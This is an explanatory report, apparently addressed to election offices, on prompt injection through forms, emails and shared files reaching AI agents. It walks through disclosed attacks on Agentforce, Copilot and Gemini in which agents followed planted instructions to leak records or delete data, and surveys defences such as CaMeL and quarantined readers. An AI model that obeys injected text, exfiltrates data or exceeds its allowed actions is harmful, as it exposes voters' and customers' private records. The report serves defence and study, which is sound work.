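Salesforce allowed data to be sent only to web addresses on an approved list, but one of those addresses had expired, so anyone could buy it and receive data. Noma said the theft would have been impossible without a way around this restriction.

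The form's description field suited the attack because it accepted long entries. A registration portal with short fields would leave less room for instructions, but an attacker could also write them in the margins of a paper form or in the covering message of an emailed application, which can be any length.

The Hacker News (2025) gives ForcedLeak a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and says it affected every organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. These organisations were exposed to the flaw but not necessarily attacked, and Martin's article reports no theft by a real attacker.

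### How Salesforce responded

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. On 8 September, Salesforce began preventing Agentforce from sending output to web addresses not on a trusted list. It also regained control of the expired address. Noma made its discovery public on 25 September, 17 days after the restriction took effect.

The restriction was mandatory, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* (2025). Administrators had to list every outside site their agents needed or risk disrupting their service.

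Salesforce's *Security Advisories* page lists two other precautions from August 2025. On 14 August, the company announced that agents would need a person's confirmation before updating a customer's contact details. On 25 August, it announced the same requirement for other actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. It described both changes as protection against prompt injection but did not connect them to Noma's report.

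The precaution of 14 August is relevant to election offices because updating a customer's contact details is much like changing a voter's address. Salesforce applied it to its own standard actions and advised customers to add confirmation to any sensitive actions they had built themselves. A county that commissioned its own "update voter record" action would need to ask its developer for a confirmation step.

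The advisories up to 2 October 2025 do not mention ForcedLeak by name. A customer who relied on them would have learned about the precautions but not the attack Noma had demonstrated.

### Later flaws in agents that read forms

After the September 2025 fix, an Agentforce agent could still read a stranger's text and search private records. Researchers later found other ways to get data out.

Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports two flaws that the security company Capsule disclosed in April 2026. PipeLeak began with a public form for sales leads in Agentforce. ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and began with a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's file- and list-sharing system.

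In September 2026, another security company, Zenity, disclosed SalesBleed, an attack on Agentforce. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, the attack used Web-to-Lead forms, as ForcedLeak had.

| Flaw | Product | Data at risk | How data could leave | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Agentforce | Information about leads | Web request to an approved address | 42 days |
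| ShareLeak | Copilot Studio | Customer data | Email | 52 days |
| PipeLeak | Agentforce | Information about leads | Email | Not known |
| SalesBleed | Agentforce | Company names, deal sizes and other customer records | Network traffic that the address restriction missed | 7 to 11 weeks |

The time for ShareLeak comes from dates given by Claw Times (2026), a minor news site. Microsoft's official record of the flaw is consistent with those dates.

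Researchers found three ways to get data out of Agentforce in little more than a year, all starting from a public form. SalesBleed evaded the restriction on web addresses that Salesforce had introduced in September 2025, and Salesforce fixed the weakness on 18 August 2026. According to Claw Times, the company said of PipeLeak that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required confirmation by default before an agent sent email. Each fix blocked one method, but given this history, an office has little reason to assume that no others exist.

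In a demonstration, Zenity asked the agent for company names and deal sizes. Zenity said the same attack could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach. If an election office used a similar agent, the damage would depend on whether its query tool could return driving licence numbers and confidential addresses, or only the few fields needed to match an application to a record.

The delay before a fix could matter close to an election. Noma and Zenity published their findings only after Salesforce had fixed the flaws. This is common practice because earlier publication would help attackers, but it means customers may use a vulnerable product for weeks without knowing it. If a researcher reported a flaw on 1 September and the vendor took 42 days to fix it, the product would remain vulnerable until 13 October, which is after many states' registration deadlines for a November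 election.

### How far to trust these disclosures

Security companies have a commercial interest in making such flaws look serious. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) shows that Capsule published its reports on ShareLeak and PipeLeak as it launched a product to block such attacks. Noma and Zenity also sell protection for AI agents. But the flaws almost certainly existed, since Salesforce and Microsoft both released fixes.

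STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) page reproduces Microsoft's assessment of ShareLeak, which rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10. An attacker needed no account and no action from a user. Microsoft lists the flaw as "Not Exploited", meaning it knew of no misuse. It could have missed some, since victims of such an attack would have little to notice.

Microsoft also rated the flaw's effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as none, meaning that it could expose data but not change it. The researchers who found the other three flaws likewise demonstrated leaks, not changes to records. Real products therefore provide stronger evidence that a form could leak voter data than that it could alter the roll. The confirmation steps that Salesforce added suggest that it took alteration seriously, but they are not evidence that anyone had achieved it.

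An office that follows security notices might not recognise a prompt injection flaw. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of ShareLeak, came out on 22 January. Microsoft's one-sentence description mentions the exposure of sensitive information over a network, but not forms or prompt injection. Capsule published its explanation only in April.

Reports conflict on whether Microsoft's fix worked. Claw Times claims that data could still leave Copilot Studio afterwards, but Security Boulevard describes the flaw as patched. Claw Times also says the fix was four months old, though by the dates it gives, it was three. The claim about data may be right, but an office would need confirmation from Capsule or Microsoft before relying on it.

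### Emails, shared files and calendar entries

An AI assistant that reads a work inbox also reads text from strangers. CivAI told election officials about a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot in 2025 that matches EchoLeak, a well-known vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could have obtained sensitive data from an account by emailing its owner, even if the owner did nothing. CivAI says there is no evidence that anyone used the flaw before it was fixed.

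In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without a click from the victim. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls them a campaign by hackers, but Simonovich, who works for the network security company Cato Networks, presents them as discoveries by Cato's own laboratory.

These flaws matter to offices that accept the Federal Post Card Application by email and have an AI assistant that can read the inbox. State governments are adopting generative AI quickly. In a 2025 survey of 51 state and territorial chief information officers, 82% said their employees used it in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. The survey did not measure what share of employees used it or whether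 election staff did.

The same article summarises a report on prompt injection by the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit. One of the report's examples is GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's search product for businesses. An attacker could put instructions in a shared document or calendar entry. If the search system retrieved that text while answering an employee's question, the instructions could cause company data to be sent to an outside server. The employee did not need to open the document or entry, because the search system supplied its text to the model.

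Google responded by separating Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise. Help Net Security reports no theft that used GeminiJack. In an election office with similar software, the search system could retrieve a stranger's application saved in a shared folder.

The AI assistant in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, read a documentation page that contained hidden instructions, then sent pieces of code and a cloud account key to an outside address. The tool's default settings already approved that address. ForcedLeak also used an approved address, so an office that relies on an approved list needs to keep checking every entry, including those the vendor supplied.

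Injected instructions can also spread between systems. The Center for Internet Security describes Morris II, a demonstration in which an AI email assistant saved a message containing hostile instructions and later wrote emails that included both the instructions and private information. If a county and a state election office both used such assistants, an application sent to the county could affect the state's assistant through the offices' ordinary correspondence.

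### A count of injected instructions on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for injected instructions that people had already published. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They also used Censys and Shodan, two services that scan computers connected to the internet.

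The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, such as passages in tutorials and news articles about the attack. Two reviewers sorted the matches, often judging groups of similar ones together, and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts.

Only the Common Crawl results can indicate how common the practice is, because the researchers queried the other two services specifically for injections. In Common Crawl, they found injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000, and on 285 hosts, or about 1 in 87,000. Much of the text was copied or followed a shared pattern, and 54 patterns accounted for 95% of the instructions.

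The table gives the apparent aims across all the data. The counts add up to more than 15,387 because some instructions had several aims.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
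| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain private data | 13 | 10 |

Only 13 of the instructions, fewer than 1 in 1,000, were attempts to obtain data. Nine were for the AI system's standing instructions, and four were for secrets.

This low number is weak evidence of what an election office might receive. Someone who puts an instruction on a web page usually does not know which AI systems will read it or what data they hold, but someone who writes to an election office knows that it holds voter records. Khodayari and colleagues found that attempts at data theft mainly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to user data and internal systems. An agent that processes voter registrations would have similar access.

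Another 157 instructions were meant to make an AI system run commands, some of which would delete database tables. In July 2025, a similarly destructive instruction got into an update of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. Help Net Security reports that it told the agent to delete files, shut down servers and remove data from the cloud. Amazon's cloud division issued a patch two days later. The incident shows that such text can reach customers through a software update, but not that it could reach them through a form.

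Many people wrote instructions to protect themselves. Some told AI systems not to collect personal information or train on their writing. Others tried to expose automated visitors by asking any AI system to include a particular word in its reply. An eligible voter who objects to AI could likewise write on a registration form that no AI system may process it. A filter might flag the form as an attack, but the voter would still be entitled to have the application processed.

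Website operators wrote most of the injected instructions in Common Crawl. About 19% came from people who had added content to someone else's site, such as a job advertisement, marketplace listing or comment. These contributors are the closest comparison to people who send in forms, since both add text to a system that another organisation runs.

About 70% of all the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. That doesn't mean hidden instructions work best. In the Spanish municipal experiment, attacks in visible text succeeded more often than those in hidden text.

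The search method makes the totals hard to interpret. The researchers looked for familiar phrases, many of them commands to ignore earlier instructions, which partly explains why 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the AI system's task. The search would normally have missed a false statement with no command in it, like the misleading incomes in the Spanish experiment. The researchers also counted every match in the technical headers that accompany web pages without checking each one, because they reasoned that such phrases have no ordinary use there. These headers contained 7,887 of the instructions, just over half the total.

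### Did the instructions work?

Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injected instructions. They supplied the pages in four formats. Some smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when the page was in plain text. Formats that preserved the page's structure reduced this to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

The difference could matter when an office converts a form into text, because an OCR transcript may lose the lines and boxes that separate a surname from a remark in the margin. Labeling each field in the transcript might preserve some of this structure, but the trials used web pages, so the benefit for forms is uncertain.

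These percentages apply to instructions that people had left on the web, most of which were crude and copied. An attacker who targeted a particular office and practiced on the model it uses could succeed more often. Some of the successes would cause little harm, since the most common instruction was only a request for random numbers.

### Job applications and academic manuscripts

Some people write instructions for an AI tool that they expect to judge them. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions that promoted a job candidate, on 40 pages across 23 hosts. They also found 502 instructions to give a positive review. The number of job candidates who try this could be much larger, because the researchers searched public web pages, not CVs sent privately to employers.

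According to the study, some employers also put injected instructions in their application process to detect candidates who have an AI agent apply on their behalf. An honest applicant who used such an agent might copy the employer's text into the reply without noticing.

Since 2025, journalists and researchers have also found hidden instructions in academic manuscripts, typically for any AI system reviewing the paper to assess it favourably. An author who adds one does not know whether a reviewer will use an LLM, but adding a sentence takes almost no effort.

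Someone sending a form to an election office could make the same gamble, but the motive would usually be different. Job candidates and authors compete for a favourable decision, whereas an election office has to register every eligible applicant who completes the process. An eligible applicant therefore gains little from manipulating the software, though an ineligible one might gain more.

None of these counts measures how often injected instructions cause harm. Calculating that would require knowing how many hostile documents AI systems read, how many of the instructions they followed and what happened next. The web study counted instructions but could not determine which AI systems had read them. Researchers got injected instructions to work in tests of Agentforce and Copilot, but they had refined their attacks in advance, so their success does not indicate how often an ordinary attempt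 would succeed.

### Evidence from election offices

None of the product flaws described here was found in an election office, and CivAI reported no actual case when it warned officials about hidden instructions. Election offices may still have been attacked, including during the November 2026 midterms. The researchers were testing general business products and had no reason to examine a county's mail.

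A successful attack could also go unnoticed. Staff in Illinois discovered the 2016 breach because the attackers' queries overloaded a server. An AI agent that made one extra search while processing a form would not cause a noticeable load.

An office that keeps text transcripts of its forms could search them for injection attempts, using the kinds of phrases that Khodayari and colleagues used. About 57% of the matches in Common Crawl were not injections. Registration forms do not contain tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so staff would probably have fewer harmless matches to review. The search would miss false statements and unusual wording, but it would find the more obvious kinds of injected instruction.

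## System designs that limit what a document can cause

In the attacks on Agentforce and Copilot Studio, a stranger's text reached a model that could also search private records and send data out. Training and filters make a model less likely to follow instructions in such text. A designer can also assume that the model will sometimes follow them, and build the rest of the system to limit the resulting harm.

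Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so they describe narrower designs that handle fewer tasks in return for security. An office can combine several of these designs.

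### Least privilege and outward channels

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task requires. For an AI agent, this covers the tools it can call, the records and fields each tool can reach, and the places it can send data. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) has an LLM set these limits for each request. An election office that processes the same kind of form all day can have a person set them once, which avoids relying on another model's judgement.

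Removing tools an agent doesn't need prevents some attacks, but not all. Wen and colleagues tested defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, with agents built on GPT-4o-mini. Injected instructions succeeded 30.7% of the time with no defence and 8.3% when the model had to choose its tools in advance and the software disabled the rest. The agent completed 61.5% of legitimate tasks with this defence, compared with 63.5% without it. The remaining attacks presumably used tools that the task needed. For example, an agent that updates addresses must have an update tool, which an attacker could use to enter a wrong address.

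The election office can also limit what each tool does. A lookup tool could take a name, birth date and identity number and return only "match" or "no match", so that a misled model never receives the voter's record. An update tool could accept only one change per form. These limits belong in the database account's permissions or the tool's code, where they apply whatever the model writes, because a limit in the prompt works only if the model follows it.

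The software's outgoing connections need similar limits. A list of approved web addresses may not be enough, as Salesforce found. Software that reads registration forms has no reason to open web pages, so an office can let it connect only to the model and the registration database and block the software's other outgoing connections. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, voters' details still leave the office, and the contract has to cover what the vendor does with them.

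### A reader without tools

A quarantined reader is a model that reads untrusted text but has no tools and can return only restricted output. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed pairing it with a second, privileged model that has tools but never sees the untrusted text. If a task requires an address from a letter, for example, the privileged model instructs the reader to find it, and ordinary software stores the answer under a name such as "address 1". The privileged model can then request that a letter be sent to "address 1", and the software fills in the real address when it carries out the request.

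The privileged model sometimes needs the answer to choose the next step. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) lets the reader pass on an answer of a restricted type, such as a choice from a list the developer wrote, but never free text. In *SPA* (2026), the reader must reply in a set format that can include a way to report failure. Forms need that option because a model that has to pick a party from a list without "unreadable" on it will choose one even when it can't read the entry.

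The weakness of the Arizona State University flow is that its prompt asks for a fixed answer but does not enforce it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses constrained decoding, in which the software lets the model choose only tokens that keep the answer valid. If the valid answers are "yes", "no" and "unreadable", a model that obeys an instruction to send an email can still produce only one of those three. It may still produce the wrong one and report a signature on an unsigned form.

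Having a separate LLM read each document also keeps one sender's text away from other people's applications. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that looks for invoices among a user's files. A separate LLM reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can cause the LLM to wrongly label it an invoice, but it cannot affect how the assistant handles the other files.

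### A plan fixed before the form is opened

In the usual agent loop, what the model has just read influences its next step. A designer can instead have the system commit to its steps before it reads any untrusted text. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the schedule that the boss receives.

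Many plans need branches, because a form may be a new registration or a change to an old one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called branch steering, in which false information sends the system down a harmful branch that the plan already contains. The paper studies agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans usually include a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement that imitates one can lead the agent to the attacker's website.

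Injected text in a registration form could steer a new application into the branch for duplicates. The designer can limit the damage by requiring a person's approval before any branch discards an application or changes a record.

Fixed plans are harder to write for unpredictable work. Foerster and colleagues' plans for computer tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo's office tasks. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models it used. Processing a registration form should need a plan closer in size to AgentDojo's.

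### Tracking where each value came from

An assistant can follow a correct plan and still use a wrong value. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested. Bob's email address is in the meeting notes, so the assistant plans to read the notes, find the address and send the document. An attacker who can add text to the notes can make the quarantined reader return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant then sends the document there without departing from its plan.

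Provenance tracking addresses this by attaching a label to every value. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two labels for trust, T for trusted and U for untrusted. If the system derives a value z from x and y, then:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ selects the least trusted label among the inputs, so a result is trusted only if every input is. Before a sensitive action, the software compares the labels with a written policy. If the choice of action or any argument lacks the label the policy requires, the software refuses the action or sends it to a person.

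A second set of labels protects privacy by listing who may read each value. When the software combines values, only people who may read all of them may read the result. For example, if registration staff and the motor vehicle agency are allowed to read a licence number, and registration staff and the applicant are allowed to read the status of an application, then only registration staff may read a letter that contains both. The software would not send that letter to the applicant.

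Some systems use more levels of trust. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) has four, from most to least trusted: trusted, supplied by the user, untrusted, and produced by the quarantined reader. It also checks the whole plan before calling any tool, and can reject a plan that would message a recipient taken from untrusted text. The check simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

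Under this rule, every update to a voter registration record must go through a clerk. The address on a form is untrusted, and so is the number of the record to change, because the software found that record using the name and birth date on the form. Involving a clerk every time is reasonable for a voter roll. The labels guarantee that no change bypasses the clerk, but they cannot distinguish an honest change from a hostile one.

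Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of approvals by letting a person endorse a piece of data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. A clerk who had confirmed the values on a form could likewise allow the record update, the confirmation letter and the archive entry with one endorsement.

Labels on data can miss information that a decision reveals. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a plan that sends the number 1 or 0 depending on the reader's answer. Both numbers come from the trusted plan, so a system that tracks only data allows either to be sent, even though the choice between them discloses the answer. An automatic letter about a failed match could similarly reveal to its recipient whether the identity number on a form was right. The designer has to treat the choice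 of letter as private information too.

### CaMeL's guarantee and its cost

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines a quarantined reader, a fixed plan and provenance tracking. A privileged LLM turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside data. A custom interpreter runs the program and passes untrusted text to the quarantined reader. The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks each tool call against security policies before making it. A policy might allow emails to trusted recipients and require the user's approval for anyone else.

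Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the central guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which planned branches the system takes but cannot add a tool call outside the plan. The interpreter enforces this, so it holds even if an injected instruction completely controls the reader.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The user's request contains no injected text. A clerk who pasted a stranger's email into the request would break this assumption.
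- The privileged model and the tools work as intended.
- The data have the right labels.
- Somebody has written correct policies and keeps them up to date.

Much of the protection comes from the policies. FIDES, a related system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had appropriate policies, but practical attacks got through every design they tested, including FIDES, when the policy checks were off. In a passage that Willison quotes, CaMeL's developers say that prompt injection is "not fully solved" and mention the burden of maintaining policies and the risk that users tire of approving actions.

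CaMeL also completes fewer tasks. In Wen and colleagues' test, it stopped every attack but finished only 30.0% of legitimate tasks, less than half the rate of the undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports almost the same result from a separate run, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 legitimate tasks. Both tests come from developers of competing systems, who had little reason to optimize CaMeL's performance.

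Peters-Gill's group, which includes Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's developers, also found that CaMeL substantially lowered the completion rate in a benchmark of professional tasks shared among several agents. The rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to process a tool's output before it has seen any. The researchers had to add exact descriptions of each tool's output to get reasonable results.

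In the same group's security test, GPT-5.5 without CaMeL resisted all 949 attacks, though the researchers warn that adaptive attacks might succeed. The case for using CaMeL with such a model is that its guarantee covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### Where the protection can fail

Connecting several protected agents can undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues placed an injected instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without additional policies, to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents followed their original plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The third agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address.

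The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and by having the interpreter keep tool output out of the instruction channel. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with the fix. Datagrid's product has different agents for intake and ballot tracking. A buyer should ask whether these agents send each other free text, and whether the receiving agent treats that text as an instruction.

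A design's name does not guarantee protection either. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a "CaMeL-style" defence on five models and found no measurable reduction in successful attacks. The defence was only a gate that checked commands against a policy, not the full CaMeL system, and the paper limits its conclusion to that version. A vendor could make a similar partial copy and also advertise it as "CaMeL-style".

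### AgentSys

AgentSys, published in February 2026, is more flexible than CaMeL but lacks its guarantee. Before the main agent calls a tool, it specifies which fields it expects back, and a temporary worker agent extracts them from the result in a separate context. The main agent can then choose its next step based on the extracted values, whereas CaMeL's fixed program can only take steps already in the plan.

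The full version adds two more LLMs as checks. One reviews any action a worker proposes that would have side effects, and the other removes instruction-like text after a refusal. The table gives Wen and colleagues' results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Design | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Tools chosen in advance | 61.5% | 8.3% |
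| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% |
| AgentSys, separate contexts only | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| AgentSys, full version | 64.4% | 0.8% |

Separate contexts provide most of the protection. The full version used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent and about half as many as CaMeL. When an automated attacker refined its instructions after each failure, the attack success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks. The banking tasks are the closest to election work because they include changing a customer's personal details.

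The software accepts a worker's answer if it is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, but does not strictly check that the answer contains only the requested fields. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct text field, such as a name, can contain an attacker's words. An office that built a similar system for one form could enforce the fields exactly, because it would know them in advance.

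### System C, rebuilt

The original System C was an agent that could look up and update voter records. The version below applies the designs in this section to the same job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications, including a CV-screening assistant, but none is in an election office, so this version is an untested proposal.

1. A quarantined reader receives the image of one form in a fresh context. It has no tools and no access to the roll. It returns the fields in an enforced format, with "unreadable" as a permitted answer.
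2. Ordinary code checks the values. A birth date must be a real date, an address must exist in the office's list of streets, and a name must fit a length limit. Anything that fails goes to a clerk.
3. Ordinary code searches the roll with a parameterised query, using the name, birth date and identity number that the reader returned. No language model receives the result.
4. If exactly one record matches, the code adds a proposed change to a queue, along with the current value and the image of the form. Its database account can add to the queue but cannot edit the roll.
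5. A clerk compares the proposal with the form and either commits the change from their own account or rejects it.

A developer writes this sequence once, so no LLM plans the work.

Suppose this system receives the form from the earlier example, and the reader follows the injected sentence about the neighbour as far as it can.

| Part of the instruction | Where it stops |
|---|---|
| Find the neighbour's record | At step 1 as written, because the reader cannot search. It can return the neighbour's details as if they were the applicant's, but it never receives the result of the search in step 3. |
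| Email the record | At step 1. The reader has no record to send, and nothing in the system can send email. |
| Change the neighbour's address | Usually at step 3, because the search finds no match without the neighbour's birth date and identity number. If the sender supplied those, the proposal reaches the clerk at step 5. |

Someone who knew the neighbour's birth date and identity number could have sent a false form in the neighbour's name without injecting any instructions. The injection may be easier to catch than a false form, because the clerk would see one name on the form and another in the proposal.

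### What still gets through

The most serious remaining problem is a false address that looks normal. Suppose an applicant writes "14 Oak Street", but a sentence that somebody else printed at the foot of the form causes the reader to return "41 Elm Street". Elm Street exists, the applicant's identity details match, and the proposal joins the queue. The format checks and the fixed sequence have worked as designed, and the address has the same "untrusted" label as a genuine one. The label identifies the form as the source but not the box on the form, which is the provenance gap that the Spanish researchers suggested.

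Names are another weakness because no fixed list can contain them all. The code can reject a surname of 300 characters, but a tight limit would also reject some real names. An instruction stored in a name field has no effect within the rebuilt system, because no language model reads the field after step 1. It could take effect later, as in ForcedLeak, if the office connected an AI assistant to the roll. The office can reduce this risk by storing the provenance label with the name in the roll.

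If the reader wrote a summary of each application for the clerk, an injected instruction could also make it write, falsely, that the office had already verified the applicant's identity. In the rebuilt system, code fills in a fixed screen with the values and the results of its own checks, and the reader has no place to write a comment. Staff might later ask for a notes field so that remarks in the margin don't get lost, but showing the clerk an image of the remark would be safer.

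### Checking each value against the form and the record

The office can catch many false addresses by comparing the reader's answer with the address box on the form. Code crops the box from the image and runs plain OCR on it. The sentence at the foot of the page is outside the box, and OCR would not follow it as an instruction anyway. In the example, OCR returns "14 Oak Street" and the reader returns "41 Elm Street", so the code stops the proposal and shows the clerk both answers beside the image of the box.

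Checking the form's birth date and identity number against the official record can help confirm whose entry to change, but the record cannot confirm a voter's new address.

The benefit of these checks is uncertain because the Spanish researchers recommended a similar one but did not test it. OCR also struggles with poor handwriting and addresses that run outside the box, which are the main reasons to use an LLM. The OCR and LLM answers would often differ on those forms, so a clerk would have to read them.

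A second vision model would read handwriting better but might be easier to fool. Foerster and colleagues used one vision model to check another's answers and found that deliberately altered images could make the model being checked give answers that the checking model accepted. They altered digital images on web pages, so the method might not work after printing and scanning.

Neither comparison detects a form that is false throughout, which is ordinary fraud. Both also depend on clerks looking at the image when the software shows it to them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

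### The objection about flexibility

Offices buy agents for work that a fixed program cannot handle. Datagrid, for example, advertises agents that accept applications in any format. The rebuilt System C cannot decide to query another agency or work out what the sender of a long covering letter wants. CaMeL's results suggest that this kind of restriction can prevent an agent from completing some of its tasks.

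How much these designs reduce a tool's usefulness depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of actions completes it whatever the data contain. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do list" is data-dependent, because the system has to read the list to know what to do. Registration intake is close to data-independent, because each state's form has the same boxes for everyone, the office runs the same checks on every form, and there are few possible outcomes.

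CaMeL failed many benchmark tasks because a model had to write a new program for each request without seeing the data. An election office's developer can write one program and test it on thousands of old forms. Such a program would therefore probably fail less often than CaMeL did on the benchmark, although nobody appears to have measured this.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair. It compares a secured agent working without human help to an undefended agent that can do anything without approval, which a careful organisation would not allow. They instead counted how many actions would need a person's approval. On AgentDojo, basic provenance tracking reduced that number by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Their own agent, which considers the labels and policies when it plans, reduced it by a factor of up to 1.9. An election office would gain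 less, because a clerk would approve every change to the roll under either design.

If intake is a fixed task, there is also less reason to buy an agent. The only LLM in the rebuilt System C has no tools, so the system is effectively System A with ordinary programs around it. It would save staff time on typing and searching, but not on reviewing changes.

Unusual applications, such as a form with a letter asking the office to keep an address confidential, would still go to staff. If staff pasted those letters into a general assistant that could search the roll and send email, they would be using System B for the documents in which a stranger can write most freely.

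## What staff review, office rules and records can catch

The rebuilt System C relies on a clerk to stop a false address that has passed every automatic check. Official guidance on AI also relies heavily on human review. A clerk can catch such an error only if they see the evidence before the software acts.

### How often people accept a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. One of the largest measured effects comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 40 mammograms with the help of AI suggestions, 12 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when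 it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

A clerk should do better at checking a printed house number than at deciding whether a faint mark counts as a signature, because the right house number is on the form. The signature decision is more like reading a mammogram because it takes judgment.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a much smaller effect. Participants made their own identification before seeing AI advice. In 9.0% of cases, members of the public switched to a wrong answer that the AI recommended, and cadets at the United States Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Committing to an answer first may have protected them. The experiment did not test whether people notice information the software omits, such as an applicant's request to keep an address confidential.

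Automation bias also depends on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The evidence for bias was much weaker among specialists doing tasks that resembled their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias tested such specialists.

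In two experiments on public-sector decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no automation bias (a tendency to defer to machines) in either experiment. In the second, however, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. If software wrongly reported that an application was incomplete, a clerk might likewise accept the report more readily for some groups of applicants than for others.

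*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes an experiment in which inaccurate advice made people less accurate, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human. So people can miss errors even when they don't defer to machines more than to other people.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found in *'Just like I thought'* that police officers followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and that adding explanations did not affect their trust. A clerk may likewise accept an ordinary-looking address produced by an injected instruction, because the clerk has no prior opinion about what the address should be.

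AI assistance can also improve a review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court files met the legal requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded to a claim. An assistant that cited the files improved their average accuracy by 6.0% and cut review time by over 25%. Checking court files is closer to registration work than reading mammograms is, but the study did not test what happens when an outsider tries to mislead the assistant.

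### Checking the form or approving a batch

If an applicant writes "14 Oak Street" and the software returns "41 Elm Street", a clerk can see the error by comparing each value with an image of the form. A clerk who is approving a list of 50 summaries can't catch it, however carefully they read, because the list shows only "41 Elm Street".

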